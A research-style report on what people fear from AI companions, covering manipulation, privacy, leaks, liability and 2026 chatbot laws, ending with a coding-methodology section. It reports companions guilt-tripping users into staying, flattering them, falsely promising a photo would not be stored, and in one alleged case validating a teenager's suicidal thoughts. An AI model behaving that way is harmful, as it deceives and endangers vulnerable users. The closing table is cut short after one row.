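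The experiments also provide little evidence about AI that manipulates people for its own purposes, because the researchers supplied the aim in each one. Zhang and Li's interviewees mostly treated this as a problem for the future. One thought current AI was too limited to be a serious concern but expected that to change. Users would also struggle to tell this kind of manipulation from the others, because a companion begging someone to stay would send the same message whether it was following a company's instructions, imitating romantic fiction or pursuing a goal of its own.

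### Who says they have been manipulated

Rainie and Anderson report that 22% of language-model users in Elon's May 2026 poll said they had felt manipulated. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) had found almost the same share, 21%, in early 2025, although weekly use among adults rose from 52% to 65% in the meantime. The figure covers all chatbot use and doesn't show which kind of manipulation people meant.

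It could easily be too low, because manipulation that works well may not feel like manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a short farewell exchange and asked what they thought of it. Compared with people who saw a neutral goodbye, those who saw the companion restrain the user, or say that it existed only for the user, were much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. Those who saw the companion hint that it had something more to say, the tactic that held people longest, were no more inclined to do either. They did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye when the researchers asked directly, but users in the middle of a chat aren't asked that question.

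Flattery is even harder for people to report. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted the flattering chatbot more, so the people it influenced had less reason to suspect it.

The 22% could also be too high. People may say they felt manipulated when a chatbot gave them a wrong answer, or when it persuaded them with good arguments and they later regretted changing their minds. Ordinary persuasion gives people reasons they can check, but the line between it and manipulation is not always clear. For example, a companion that says "your daughter needs you" to get a man with chest pains to see a doctor is using his emotions to influence him for his own good.

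For De Freitas and colleagues, the farewell messages would have been harder to call manipulative if people had stayed because they were having fun. That test is reasonable for an extra minute of chat, but it fails for flattery, which people enjoy. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that he was right to cut off his brother may be delighted with its advice, and would probably tell a pollster that no AI had ever manipulated him.

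## What do people fear will happen to their data?

The company behind an AI companion normally has a copy of users' conversations, though these can feel as private as a diary. People fear that the company might collect more than they meant to give, or use it for something else, such as advertising or training new models. They also fear that hackers might steal the data, or that an employee or a family member, such as a wife, might read it.

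Mathur and colleagues' codes for data privacy and data misuse don't distinguish between advertisers using people's data and employees snooping through it. Someone who doesn't mind targeted adverts may still be horrified to learn that a stranger has read their chats.

*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. The most common fear, which 11 of them raised, was that other people would see their conversations, especially friends, relatives or colleagues. One man gave the example of a user who discovers through a chatbot that he is gay, and whose parents or wife might find out from a leak.

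Seven interviewees worried that the platform might monitor them, censor them or sell their data. A woman in China got shopping recommendations that seemed to match her chats. She also deleted an app that, according to other users, could turn on her camera. Six people worried that the AI itself would find out or remember too much, and one said it would be scary if his companion suddenly used his real name.

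People also report high concern when researchers bring up the danger first. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of more than 1,200 Americans, average concern about being manipulated into giving up information was 5.26 out of 7, compared with 4.56 about AI threatening jobs.

### Why social AI raises the stakes

An AI companion gets better the more its user tells it. For example, it can ask how a job interview went only if it remembers that there was one. When Mathur and colleagues asked what makes an AI seem socially intelligent, 29.5% of participants mentioned recognising emotions and 12% mentioned remembering things between conversations. One person admired an Alexa assistant that knew their habits, order history and favourite music, but added that it could be "too intelligent at times".

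Under a common privacy rule, a company should collect only the data its service needs. The rule is weaker for AI companions because they can use almost any data. The Mozilla Foundation's *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart* asks how anyone could say how much is too much when "taking your intimate and personal data is the service".

Some apps also encourage people to say more. *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (Pandit, Rauh and colleagues, 2026) examines five companion apps for the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Replika has a diary that steers users towards particular topics. Replika, Linky and Paradot all score the relationship between user and character, and higher scores unlock features such as more intimacy. The researchers believe the companies intend features like the diary and scores to draw out personal information, but they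 could not confirm how well these features work.

Social AI can also infer things that a user never said. One participant in Mathur and colleagues' survey was impressed that a chatbot could "pick up on pieces of the puzzle that I did not tell it". Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, found that Replika stores some of its inferences about users. They had another AI chat with Replika as people with different personalities, then looked at the files on a simulated phone. Replika had built a table of facts about each user, including interests and personality traits that its software had identified.

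Such guesses can also draw on sources other than text. Emotion AI is software that estimates how people feel, and the University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024) lists vocal tone, facial expressions and data from wearable devices among its inputs. People can choose not to tell a chatbot that they are depressed, but they can't easily control what their voice reveals. The same article reports that workers fear being watched and being misunderstood. More accurate software would ease the fear of being misunderstood but worsen the fear of being watched.

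Americans seem to dislike emotion AI almost everywhere. Nazanin Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber surveyed nearly 600 people about its use in 11 settings, including job interviews, cars, schools and children's toys. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort was low in all of them, even health care, where it was highest. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise. Ingber argues that the software's inferences about emotions raise privacy concerns even if they are wrong, as many experts say they are.

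The university's summary is confusing about who is most uncomfortable with emotion AI. It says that minorities and people with disabilities are less comfortable, but also that people of colour are generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. The second statement is more specific, so it is probably more reliable on race.

People may be more tolerant when the purpose is clear. One of Mathur and colleagues' scenarios described a hospital chatbot that monitors for distress. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their willingness to use it at only 0.55 on average, but rated how glad they were that it existed for others at 0.75.

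### What people would let a home robot record

Mathur and colleagues also asked what data people would let a social robot in their home use and store. They asked about four versions of the robot, which either acted on its own or was controlled remotely by a person, and stored data either locally or in the cloud. For each version, people could tick speech or video, recorded either continuously or only during interactions with the robot, or "none of the above". The percentages below are shares of all 200 participants.

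| Robot and storage | Speech, during use | Speech, continuous | Video, during use | Video, continuous | People who left it blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, local | 76.5% | 23.0% | 63.0% | 19.0% | 31 |
| Autonomous, cloud | 68.5% | 9.0% | 46.0% | 6.0% | 57 |
| Human operator, local | 66.0% | 13.5% | 52.0% | 10.0% | 53 |
| Human operator, cloud | 61.0% | 6.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 72 |

Participants cared most about when the robot records. Three-quarters would let an autonomous robot with local storage record what they say to it, but fewer than a quarter would let it listen all the time. A robot that is always listening picks up arguments, phone calls and visitors, even when no one has chosen to talk to it.

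People were also less willing to allow video than speech. For recording during use, this gap was wider when the data went to the cloud. With local storage, 23% allowed an autonomous robot to listen continuously, but only 9% did with cloud storage. They may have been thinking of leaks, or of what the company might do with the recordings.

Adding a human operator lowered every figure. The researchers had told participants that the operator would see the data, so the comparison partly tests how people feel about human access. But the operator would also be a stranger moving a machine around their home, which some people would dislike even if the machine recorded nothing.

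Blank answers make some of these contrasts uncertain. The number of people who left the question blank rose from 31 in the least intrusive version to 72 in the most intrusive, and the percentages count all of them as allowing nothing. That may be roughly right, because many people who objected probably left the boxes empty instead of ticking "none of the above". In the most intrusive version, 124 of the 128 people who answered allowed some recording of speech, so at most four ticked "none of the above", which is suspiciously few.

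However, if the blanks were only skipped questions, part of the pattern would disappear. Among people who answered, about 91% allowed speech recording during use in the least intrusive version and 95% in the most intrusive one. Whichever way the blanks are interpreted, people still preferred recording only during use, and preferred speech to video.

The answers also seem to conflict with how participants responded to the scenarios. Of the four services, they were most willing to use the fall alarm for an elderly parent, but a robot can notice a fall only if it is sensing when nobody is talking to it. Some participants may have expected it to detect a fall without storing anything. Others may not have noticed the conflict, and a company selling such a robot would have to explain it to them.

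### What Replika users share and worry about

For *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues studied 111 posts and 4,401 comments from the main Replika forum on Reddit. They drew the posts at random from nearly 2,000 collected in May 2024, and stopped when new posts no longer added new themes. They reworded the quotations to protect the writers, so the study's title may not be anyone's exact words.

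Users told Replika about their daily lives, their mental health and their sexual preferences. Many saw this as a normal part of building a relationship. One user said they hid nothing from their Replika, which wrote everything in its diary at the end of each day. Another wanted to share more by connecting Replika to their calendar, music and health app.

Users rarely discussed privacy explicitly. The researchers applied their privacy code 29 times, compared with 132 for frustration and 223 for explicit content. Those who discussed privacy often referred to a critical review by the Mozilla Foundation. The foundation's *Creepy.exe* found that 10 of 11 romantic chatbots failed minimum security standards and that Replika accepted passwords as weak as "11111111".

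Some users asked whether adverts would start to reflect what they had told their companion. One thought the company wanted data more than money and lost interest in users after six or seven months because it had enough data. Another imagined someone in Russia using the chats to blackmail people with sensitive jobs. Users who acted out controversial sexual scenarios worried that the authorities or Replika might use the conversations against them.

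Some of these users had started censoring themselves. Others moved to rival apps, where a different company holds their data and the risk remains. A few recommended running an AI on one's own computer so that no company sees the chats. This is the most complete protection anyone in the study mentioned, but it takes some technical skill. One user had tried several rival apps, found none as good as Replika, and concluded that a local AI was the only trustworthy option.

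Replika users may care about privacy even though few posts were about it. In February 2023 the company restricted sexual roleplay, and users filled much of the forum with angry posts about the change. People who worry a lot about privacy may also have left the app or never joined it.

Ma and colleagues' interviewees described more precautions. Nine hid their own or other people's identities, for instance by playing a character or using false names. Seven kept their AI relationship separate from the rest of their lives by using separate accounts or software that disguised their location. One man sometimes wrote in Russian, hoping the platform would struggle to read it, although the company could presumably get a translation, since its chatbot can answer in Russian. Only five tried to control what the company did with their data, for instance by turning off its use for training.

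Most of these precautions are meant to keep users from being recognized. This fits the most common fear in the interviews, which was exposure to people they know. The precautions do much less to stop a company from building a detailed profile of a user whose name it doesn't have and using that profile to persuade them.

### Why people confide anyway

Thirteen of the 17 interviewees had told their AI partners personal details, including traumatic memories, medical conditions and sexual experiences. Yet most of the group were also at least somewhat worried about privacy. The interviews provide some evidence for each of several explanations for this.

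Resignation about privacy is one reason people confide in AI companions. An American man reasoned that his personal information was already so widely available that sharing it was unavoidable. But he hadn't given up completely, since he used a false name in his companion's online community. Many of the interviewees took precautions, which suggests that resignation wasn't the main reason they confided.

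Other people thought the benefit was worth the risk. A woman who credited her AI partner with making her a better person said, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day." Nine interviewees who were lonely or lacked emotional support said their need for connection mattered more than privacy. People who thought the risk was tiny also considered it worth taking, including one who called her data "one drop of water in the sea".

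This explanation assumes that people know what they are giving up, but often they don't. One woman didn't know her chats had been available for training until she found the switch to turn this off, "hidden away in a corner". She felt deceived. She might have agreed to this if the company had explained it and given her a choice.

The best-supported explanation for why people confide in a companion is that it feels like talking to a friend. All 17 people said they became more open as their emotional connection deepened. Resignation doesn't explain this well, because a person who thinks privacy is already lost has no reason to hold back at the start. Some interviewees also compared the AI with people rather than with other software. One felt safe with an AI because it wouldn't take screenshots of her messages and gossip about them, as some of her friends had.

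An AI companion may not gossip, but the company that runs it also receives the user's messages. One woman wanted to send her AI partner a photo and told it she was worried about privacy. It assured her that it wouldn't store the picture, so she sent it. The chatbot couldn't guarantee this, because the company decides what to keep. Similarly, a Replika user reported that the companion said during sexual roleplay that it would tell the company nothing.

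Even this evidence can be explained another way. A closer relationship also gives a user more comfort, so people who were weighing benefits against risks would also confide more over time. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by reminding some users during a chat that staff might read it. If those users then held back, it would suggest that they had been thinking only of their companion. Ma and colleagues recommend such reminders but did not test them.

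Trust in the company also matters to some people. One man trusted Nomi because it was small, he had talked to its chief executive online, and the company insisted that it encrypted its data. Encryption protects chats from outsiders, but it doesn't necessarily stop the company from reading them, since its AI normally has to process the text to reply.

### What companies do with the conversations

The fear that staff might read chats is reasonable. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed the developer of Seewa AI, a companion platform he built in three weeks. The site advertised that all conversations were encrypted and stayed between users and their companions, but he could open every chat and photo. "It's scary how much people trust websites and send sensitive data," he said.

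Larger companies are more open about staff access to chats, at least in their legal documents. In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms. All three Western platforms (Replika, Nomi and Grok's companion Ani) reserve the right to let authorised staff view users' content. These documents show what the companies allow themselves to do, but nobody outside the companies knows how often staff actually read chats.

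Training is the best documented secondary use. All six platforms say they may use what people write to train or improve their systems, but only three let users refuse. Grok has a switch in its settings, users of the Chinese app Zhumengdao have to contact the company, and Maoxiang, also Chinese, offers both methods. Replika treats training as necessary for providing its service, which according to Pandit and colleagues implies that users have no choice.

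Promises from a company's current managers may also not last. Nomi's terms allow the use of people's content in the "financing, sale, [or] transfer" of the service, so someone else could end up owning the chats of the man who trusted Nomi's chief executive.

The evidence on advertising is more mixed. The makers of all five apps that Pandit and colleagues examined acknowledge using data for advertising. Comeaux and colleagues intercepted the data that six apps sent over the network. Replika sent data to Facebook and several analytics firms, and Linky shared users' GPS location with Google's advertising service. Two other apps, Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI, could record up to 41 measures of each user's behaviour.

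This confirms that companion apps track people for advertisers. The researchers could not always tell what the data contained, so the fear that advertisers read the conversations remains unconfirmed. Replika says it doesn't share users' profiles with third parties, which could be true even though it sends out usage statistics. An advert that matches last night's chat could also be based on something else the person did online.

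Deleting a chat doesn't always erase it. After deleting a Replika account, Comeaux and colleagues could still recover whole conversations from crash logs on the phone. When they cleared a chat in Linky, the app started a new one and left the old one in its database. They could no longer access Kindroid chats after deleting the account. Reading this leftover data requires deep access to the phone, so it is a bigger risk for someone under police investigation than for someone whose flatmate might look through their phone. One of Ma and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that American courts can't force a wife to testify against her husband, but he knew of no such protection for what people tell an AI.

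In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from processing Italian users' personal data, but only partly because of the fears described here. Its main reasons were the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and the lack of any age check. Pandit and colleagues believe that the five apps they examined clearly break British and European data protection law, for example because Linky and Nomi say they may use personal data for "any purpose". This is their reading of the law, not a ruling, although they have presented their work to the Irish regulator.

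The fear that came up most in the interviews was exposure, which has happened repeatedly. On 28 August 2025, Cybernews researchers found an unprotected system belonging to the developer of Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, according to Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. Anyone who knew its address could watch private conversations as they took place. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* reports that the system exposed 43 million messages from more than 400,000 people.

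General chatbot apps have leaked conversations too. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a leak from Chat & Ask AI, an app that connects people to models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The exposed messages include some from people asking about suicide. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that the researcher who found them said he had been able to access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

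In both of these cases a researcher found the data, and an open database doesn't prove that anyone hostile copied it. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) describes a worse case, in which somebody posted a database from MyLovely.AI, an app for creating AI girlfriends and sexual images, on a dark web forum. The leak affected 106,362 registered users and included explicit images, the exact requests people had typed, and their email addresses. A user who called himself Bob in every chat to hide his identity would have had little protection if he had signed up with his ordinary email.

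## Who do people think should answer for harm?

Some people doubt that anyone will put things right when a companion app leaks private chats or gives dangerous advice. In the survey by Mathur and colleagues, 20 of the 200 participants worried that social AI has too little oversight, responsibility or regulation.

The researchers print only one such answer, which begins "There are no guardrails in place, ethically". The writer doesn't say whether guardrails would be laws, limits built into the software, or professional standards like those for nurses. The writer was especially unhappy about AI in healthcare, found it undependable for serious matters, and saw it mainly as a way to avoid needing human workers. Better regulation might not satisfy this person, who might prefer hospitals not to use AI at all.

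The count of 20 probably misses some people. Another participant complained that when AI monitors emotions, "it's not always clear who controls it". Mathur and colleagues coded this answer under data privacy, but it is also about accountability.

Someone who says that nobody is accountable may have any of four gaps in mind:

- No rule forbids what the chatbot did.
- A rule forbids it, but nobody enforces the rule.
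- Nobody can tell which company or person was responsible.
- The person who was harmed gets no remedy, even if the company pays a fine.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. For example, a strict new law achieves little if officials don't have time to enforce it, and a fine paid to the state doesn't help a family pay its medical bills.

### Who could have prevented the harm?

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks every night to a character on a companion app. The app's operator rents its language model from another company, the developer. One night she writes that she can't go on. The character replies that nobody else understands her and that she shouldn't tell her parents.

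By training the model, the developer influenced how readily the character agrees with people and how it responds to despair. The developer could have tested for replies like this before selling access. But it may not know that this user is 15, or even that the operator runs a companion app.

The operator has the most control over what happens in a conversation. It decides whether to check ages, what instructions the character gets, how long a session can last and what the app does when someone mentions suicide. It also stores the conversation on its servers.

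Parents can take away a child's phone, use any parental controls the app offers, or talk to the child, but only if they know something is wrong. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul read a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. He had told a chatbot, but not his parents, of his intentions.

A regulator can set rules beforehand and punish the company afterwards, but it can't intervene during a chat and will probably hear about a harmful one only through a complaint or a lawsuit.

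In one of the best-known real cases, OpenAI both developed and operated the chatbot. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, according to a California Legislature analysis. The lawmakers behind a bill named after him said in a California State Senate press release that the chatbot had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he had. If so, OpenAI's records contained warning signs that neither his parents nor a regulator could see.

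Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Families who sued over Character.AI's chatbots also sued Google, and the two companies settled several of these cases in January 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. A settlement can compensate a family without deciding how much each company was to blame.

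### What people want

Many Americans want AI companies to be legally liable for the harm they cause. Anthropic's Public Record survey asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, and 47% put legal liability in their top three, more than any other answer. Putting safety ahead of growth came next at 44%, while 29% chose powerful independent watchdogs and 27% wanted companies to develop AI more slowly for safety.

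Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. Anthropic is an AI company itself, so it had little to gain from publishing such a low figure.

People also want the government to act, though few trust it much more than they trust the companies. In the same survey, 71% said the government should have a role in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it, and 19% trusted state and local governments to do so. Support for a substantial government role was highest for privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%).

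Liability may be popular because it requires less from the government. A family can sue without waiting for an agency to act, and a judge or jury decides the case. However, the survey had no question about why people chose liability, and some may just want companies to be punished.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew survey that put companionship use at 4%, found similar distrust. Of the 5,119 adults surveyed, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

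Much of this distrust seems to depend on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats without confidence in government regulation rose by 20 points to 74%. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. More Democrats than Republicans now also distrust companies (65% against 53%), whereas the parties barely differed two years earlier. But majorities of both parties in Anthropic's survey wanted the government involved.

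Both surveys asked about AI in general. Someone who wants companies to be liable might be thinking of a self-driving car, and might feel differently if the person harmed was an adult who chose to confide in Replika.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

American states have written most of the rules that apply specifically to AI companions. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

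| Measure | Status | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 | Rule, enforcement | Users cannot sue under it |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Rule, remedy | Says little about flattery or dependence |
| New York's law on minors | Starts 1 January 2027 | Rule, enforcement, responsible party | Adults; vague definitions |
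| California's SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 | Rule, enforcement, remedy | Adults; companies that only supply models |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened September 2025 | Evidence for enforcement | Rule, remedy |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Rule, enforcement | Compensation for users |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 | Responsible party, remedy | Does not set design rules in advance |
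| Eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI | Undecided | Enforcement | Payment to individual users |
| Private lawsuits against OpenAI | Undecided | Remedy | Each family has to prove its case |

There are now some rules, at least for children. By July 2026, 12 states had passed a chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all the laws enacted by mid-2026 require operators to remind users that they are talking to AI and to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. In most states, adults get little protection beyond this, so a lonely adult whose companion begs him not to log off has far fewer protections than a teenager would.

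California has the most detailed rules, set out in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Operators that admit children will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering them excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. By default, they will also have to switch off the chatbot's notifications and its memory of earlier conversations, and limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

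The law covers both parts of the reply to the 15-year-old. An operator must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child or discouraging the child from taking a safety concern to a suitable adult. A single bad reply wouldn't prove that the operator had failed to take those measures.

Under California's chatbot law, parents might not get a warning that their child is at risk of self-harm. If a threat is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must try to notify a parent in every case only once it knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves after the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports a stronger rule, that operators must alert parents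 when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

The new law may also leave children with less protection for six months. It removes the duties SB 243 placed on operators who know a user is a minor, such as telling the child they are talking to AI. Nothing in the text delays this removal, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws do. The replacement duties start six months later. SB 243's rules on suicide and self-harm, which protect users of all ages, stay in force throughout.

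New York's new law prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" features for users under 18, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A companion may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, has emotions or has an actual relationship with them, and it may not flatter them or encourage secrecy.

### Who enforces the rules, and against whom?

In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and will run a website for complaints, LaCasse reports. California's maximum penalty is $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million.

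California also requires independent audits of child safety, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. People who trust experts more than companies might welcome this, but they will only be able to read high-level summaries of the reports. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. That would include a one-man platform like Seewa AI, whose developer could open every chat.

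Officials can also sue under older consumer protection laws, which can cover harm to adults and don't depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a companion. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, seven of them Republicans, sued OpenAI under such laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

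The new state laws mostly hold the operator responsible. California defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. In the case of the 15-year-old, this clearly covers the app company, but the developer could argue that it only supplied a model. New York has gone further in the bill text published by its State Senate, where a "responsible party" can also be an individual who controls whether the operator complies, which could include an executive.

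Families have the clearest route to a remedy in California. SB 243 already lets people sue if a violation injures them. SB 1119 will let a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, claim damages and legal costs. Emotional harm will count only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Operators will also have to keep conversations that show serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years, which should make it easier for families to get evidence.

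Only the attorney general can enforce New York's first companion law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Levy also describes suits by the attorney general's office under the newer law. That law voids any waiver of liability in a company's terms of service, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Individuals will be able to sue in Oregon and Washington too. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that they can claim statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law, so a user doesn't have to prove what months of distress were worth in money.

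The federal government has done much less. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and monitor them for harm to children. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement, but it doesn't create rules or compensate anyone. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for minors. Levy reported in October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it either.

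The European Union relies on broader laws. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Authorities can fine companies that break the ban, but users don't receive the money. The revised Product Liability Directive should help users more. It treats software as a product, counts medically recognised psychological damage as an injury, and allows claims against the makers of both the finished product and any defective component. The parents of the 15-year-old might therefore have a claim against the developer as well as the operator.

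### Would strict rules take away support?

These laws restrict some of the behaviour that users like in companions. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) acknowledges that companions can offer support and comfort. A teenager with no one else to talk to may value a chatbot that remembers last week's argument and claims to care about it, and California and New York are restricting both behaviours.

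Gavin Newsom, California's governor, had a similar worry when he vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he said he wanted to protect children without a measure that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, argued that an early version of New York's bill would cover homework tutors and accessibility tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might therefore make its chatbot cold towards every child.

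Supporters reply that children can get comfort without a machine that pretends to love them. More than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigned for it. California's law lets parents loosen the default limits and explicitly allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (quoted in Lecher).

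This is a good reply for a child with helpful parents, but it works less well for one whose parents are the problem, because the limits stay in place unless the child links a parent's account. The law tells operators not to alert a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm, but operators would have to judge that risk from a chat.

Companies might also decide to exclude children, since a Californian operator that does so avoids most of the new duties. Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s distressed many teenagers who relied on its bots, though some of them may have been better off without the app. Strict duties could make such exclusions more common, even if lawmakers only wanted safer companions.

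### Would everyone have to prove their age?

A law that protects only children gives companies a reason to check users' ages. For adults who hide their names from companion apps, handing over a passport to prove their age could be worse than the harm the law prevents. If an app stored the passport with their chats, a leak would expose both.

Both states have tried to limit this problem. LaCasse reports that New York requires operators to offer an age check that doesn't use government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards. California relies on an age bracket sent by the phone's operating system or app store, so the companion app doesn't need to see an identity document. Operators there can also skip the check and give every user the protections meant for children.

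Skipping the check protects privacy, but adults would then lose romantic conversations too, so an app that sells AI girlfriends is unlikely to skip it. New York's deletion rule also depends on companies doing what they promise, because an adult who uploads a passport can't easily confirm that the company has deleted it.

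## How is a codebook of concerns built, and how do its choices shape the results?

A finding such as "16.5% worry about data privacy" depends on the list of codes the researchers wrote. Mathur and colleagues wrote theirs after reading 20 of their 200 answers. Other careful researchers could have written a different list from the same answers and reported a different top concern.

### From 20 answers to 200

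Mathur and colleagues built and applied their codebook in five steps:

1. Two of the authors read the same 20 answers and each wrote a list of codes, taking the categories from the answers themselves.
2. They met, merged the codes that overlapped and clarified the definitions.
3. Each of them coded 30 new answers alone. Their agreement on the question about concerns, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89. On this scale 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.
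4. They gave the definitions and coding rules to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, which coded the remaining answers in a single run. They told it to reply only with names from the list. On the 30 test answers, alpha for the two authors and the model together was 0.84.
5. They checked the finished data by hand for missing, invalid or inconsistent codes.

Using new answers in the third step made the test fairer, because the researchers had shaped their definitions around the first 20 answers and would probably have agreed about those anyway.

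The 0.84 includes the agreement between the two authors, so it doesn't measure only how well the model agrees with them. If the three pairs of coders count equally, the model's agreement with the two authors averages a little over 0.81, which is still high.

Twenty answers are not many to build a codebook from. More than a third of participants had no concerns, so probably only about 13 of the 20 answers described any, and the codebook has 12 codes for concerns. A worry that 5% of participants share has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 20 randomly chosen answers. The model would then have no code for it, though the authors might notice it in their final check. For example, 4% of the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed worried about environmental harm. Mathur and colleagues have no code for this and no "other" category, so readers can't tell whether anyone mentioned it.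 Researchers can reduce this risk by reading until new answers stop suggesting new codes, as Henriksen and colleagues did with posts about Replika.

A language model can also help find the categories. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. One researcher developed themes from the answers of 105 of them. GPT-4 then went through everyone's answers in batches of 300, listing five to ten themes per batch and estimating how common each was. The two sets of themes overlapped substantially. Using the model as well could reveal themes the researcher had missed, but its percentages are estimates for whole batches, so nobody can look up which answers it counted.

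Some researchers use no codebook. Rostami, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support*, collected 85 students' concerns about talking to an AI and noted recurring topics, including privacy and emotional understanding. They say they did no formal or independent coding. Their summary shows that students raised these topics, but not how many did.

Researchers also have to decide how much text to code. Anthropic counted 26.7% of people as raising unreliability when its classifiers coded only answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when they coded the whole interview for substantial discussion of the problem. The two definitions also differ slightly, but people had more chances to mention the problem over a whole interview.

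### How Krippendorff's alpha works

Most answers don't mention most concerns, so two coders can agree very often even if they are bad at spotting a concern. In Mathur and colleagues' survey, only 2% of participants were uneasy about physical robots, so a coder who marked every answer "no" for that code without reading it would agree with a careful colleague about 98% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

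alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of answers on which the coders differ. Expected disagreement is how often two judgements would differ if someone drew them at random from all the judgements the coders made. As Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement*, the standard version of alpha doesn't put the first judgement back before drawing the second. For one yes-or-no code, this gives:

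expected disagreement = 2 × yeses × noes ÷ (total × (total − 1))

Suppose two coders read 30 answers and decide whether each one mentions manipulation. Both say yes to 4 answers, both say no to 24, and they differ on 2. They agree on 28 of the 30, or 93%, so observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 30, or 0.067.

The two coders made 60 judgements in total. The 4 shared yeses count twice and each disagreement adds one yes, which makes 10 yeses and 50 noes. Expected disagreement is 2 × 10 × 50 ÷ (60 × 59), or 0.282. Alpha is 1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.282, or 0.76.

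The table compares this case with three in which the code is rarer.

| Both yes | Both no | Differ | Agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 93% | 0.282 | 0.76 |
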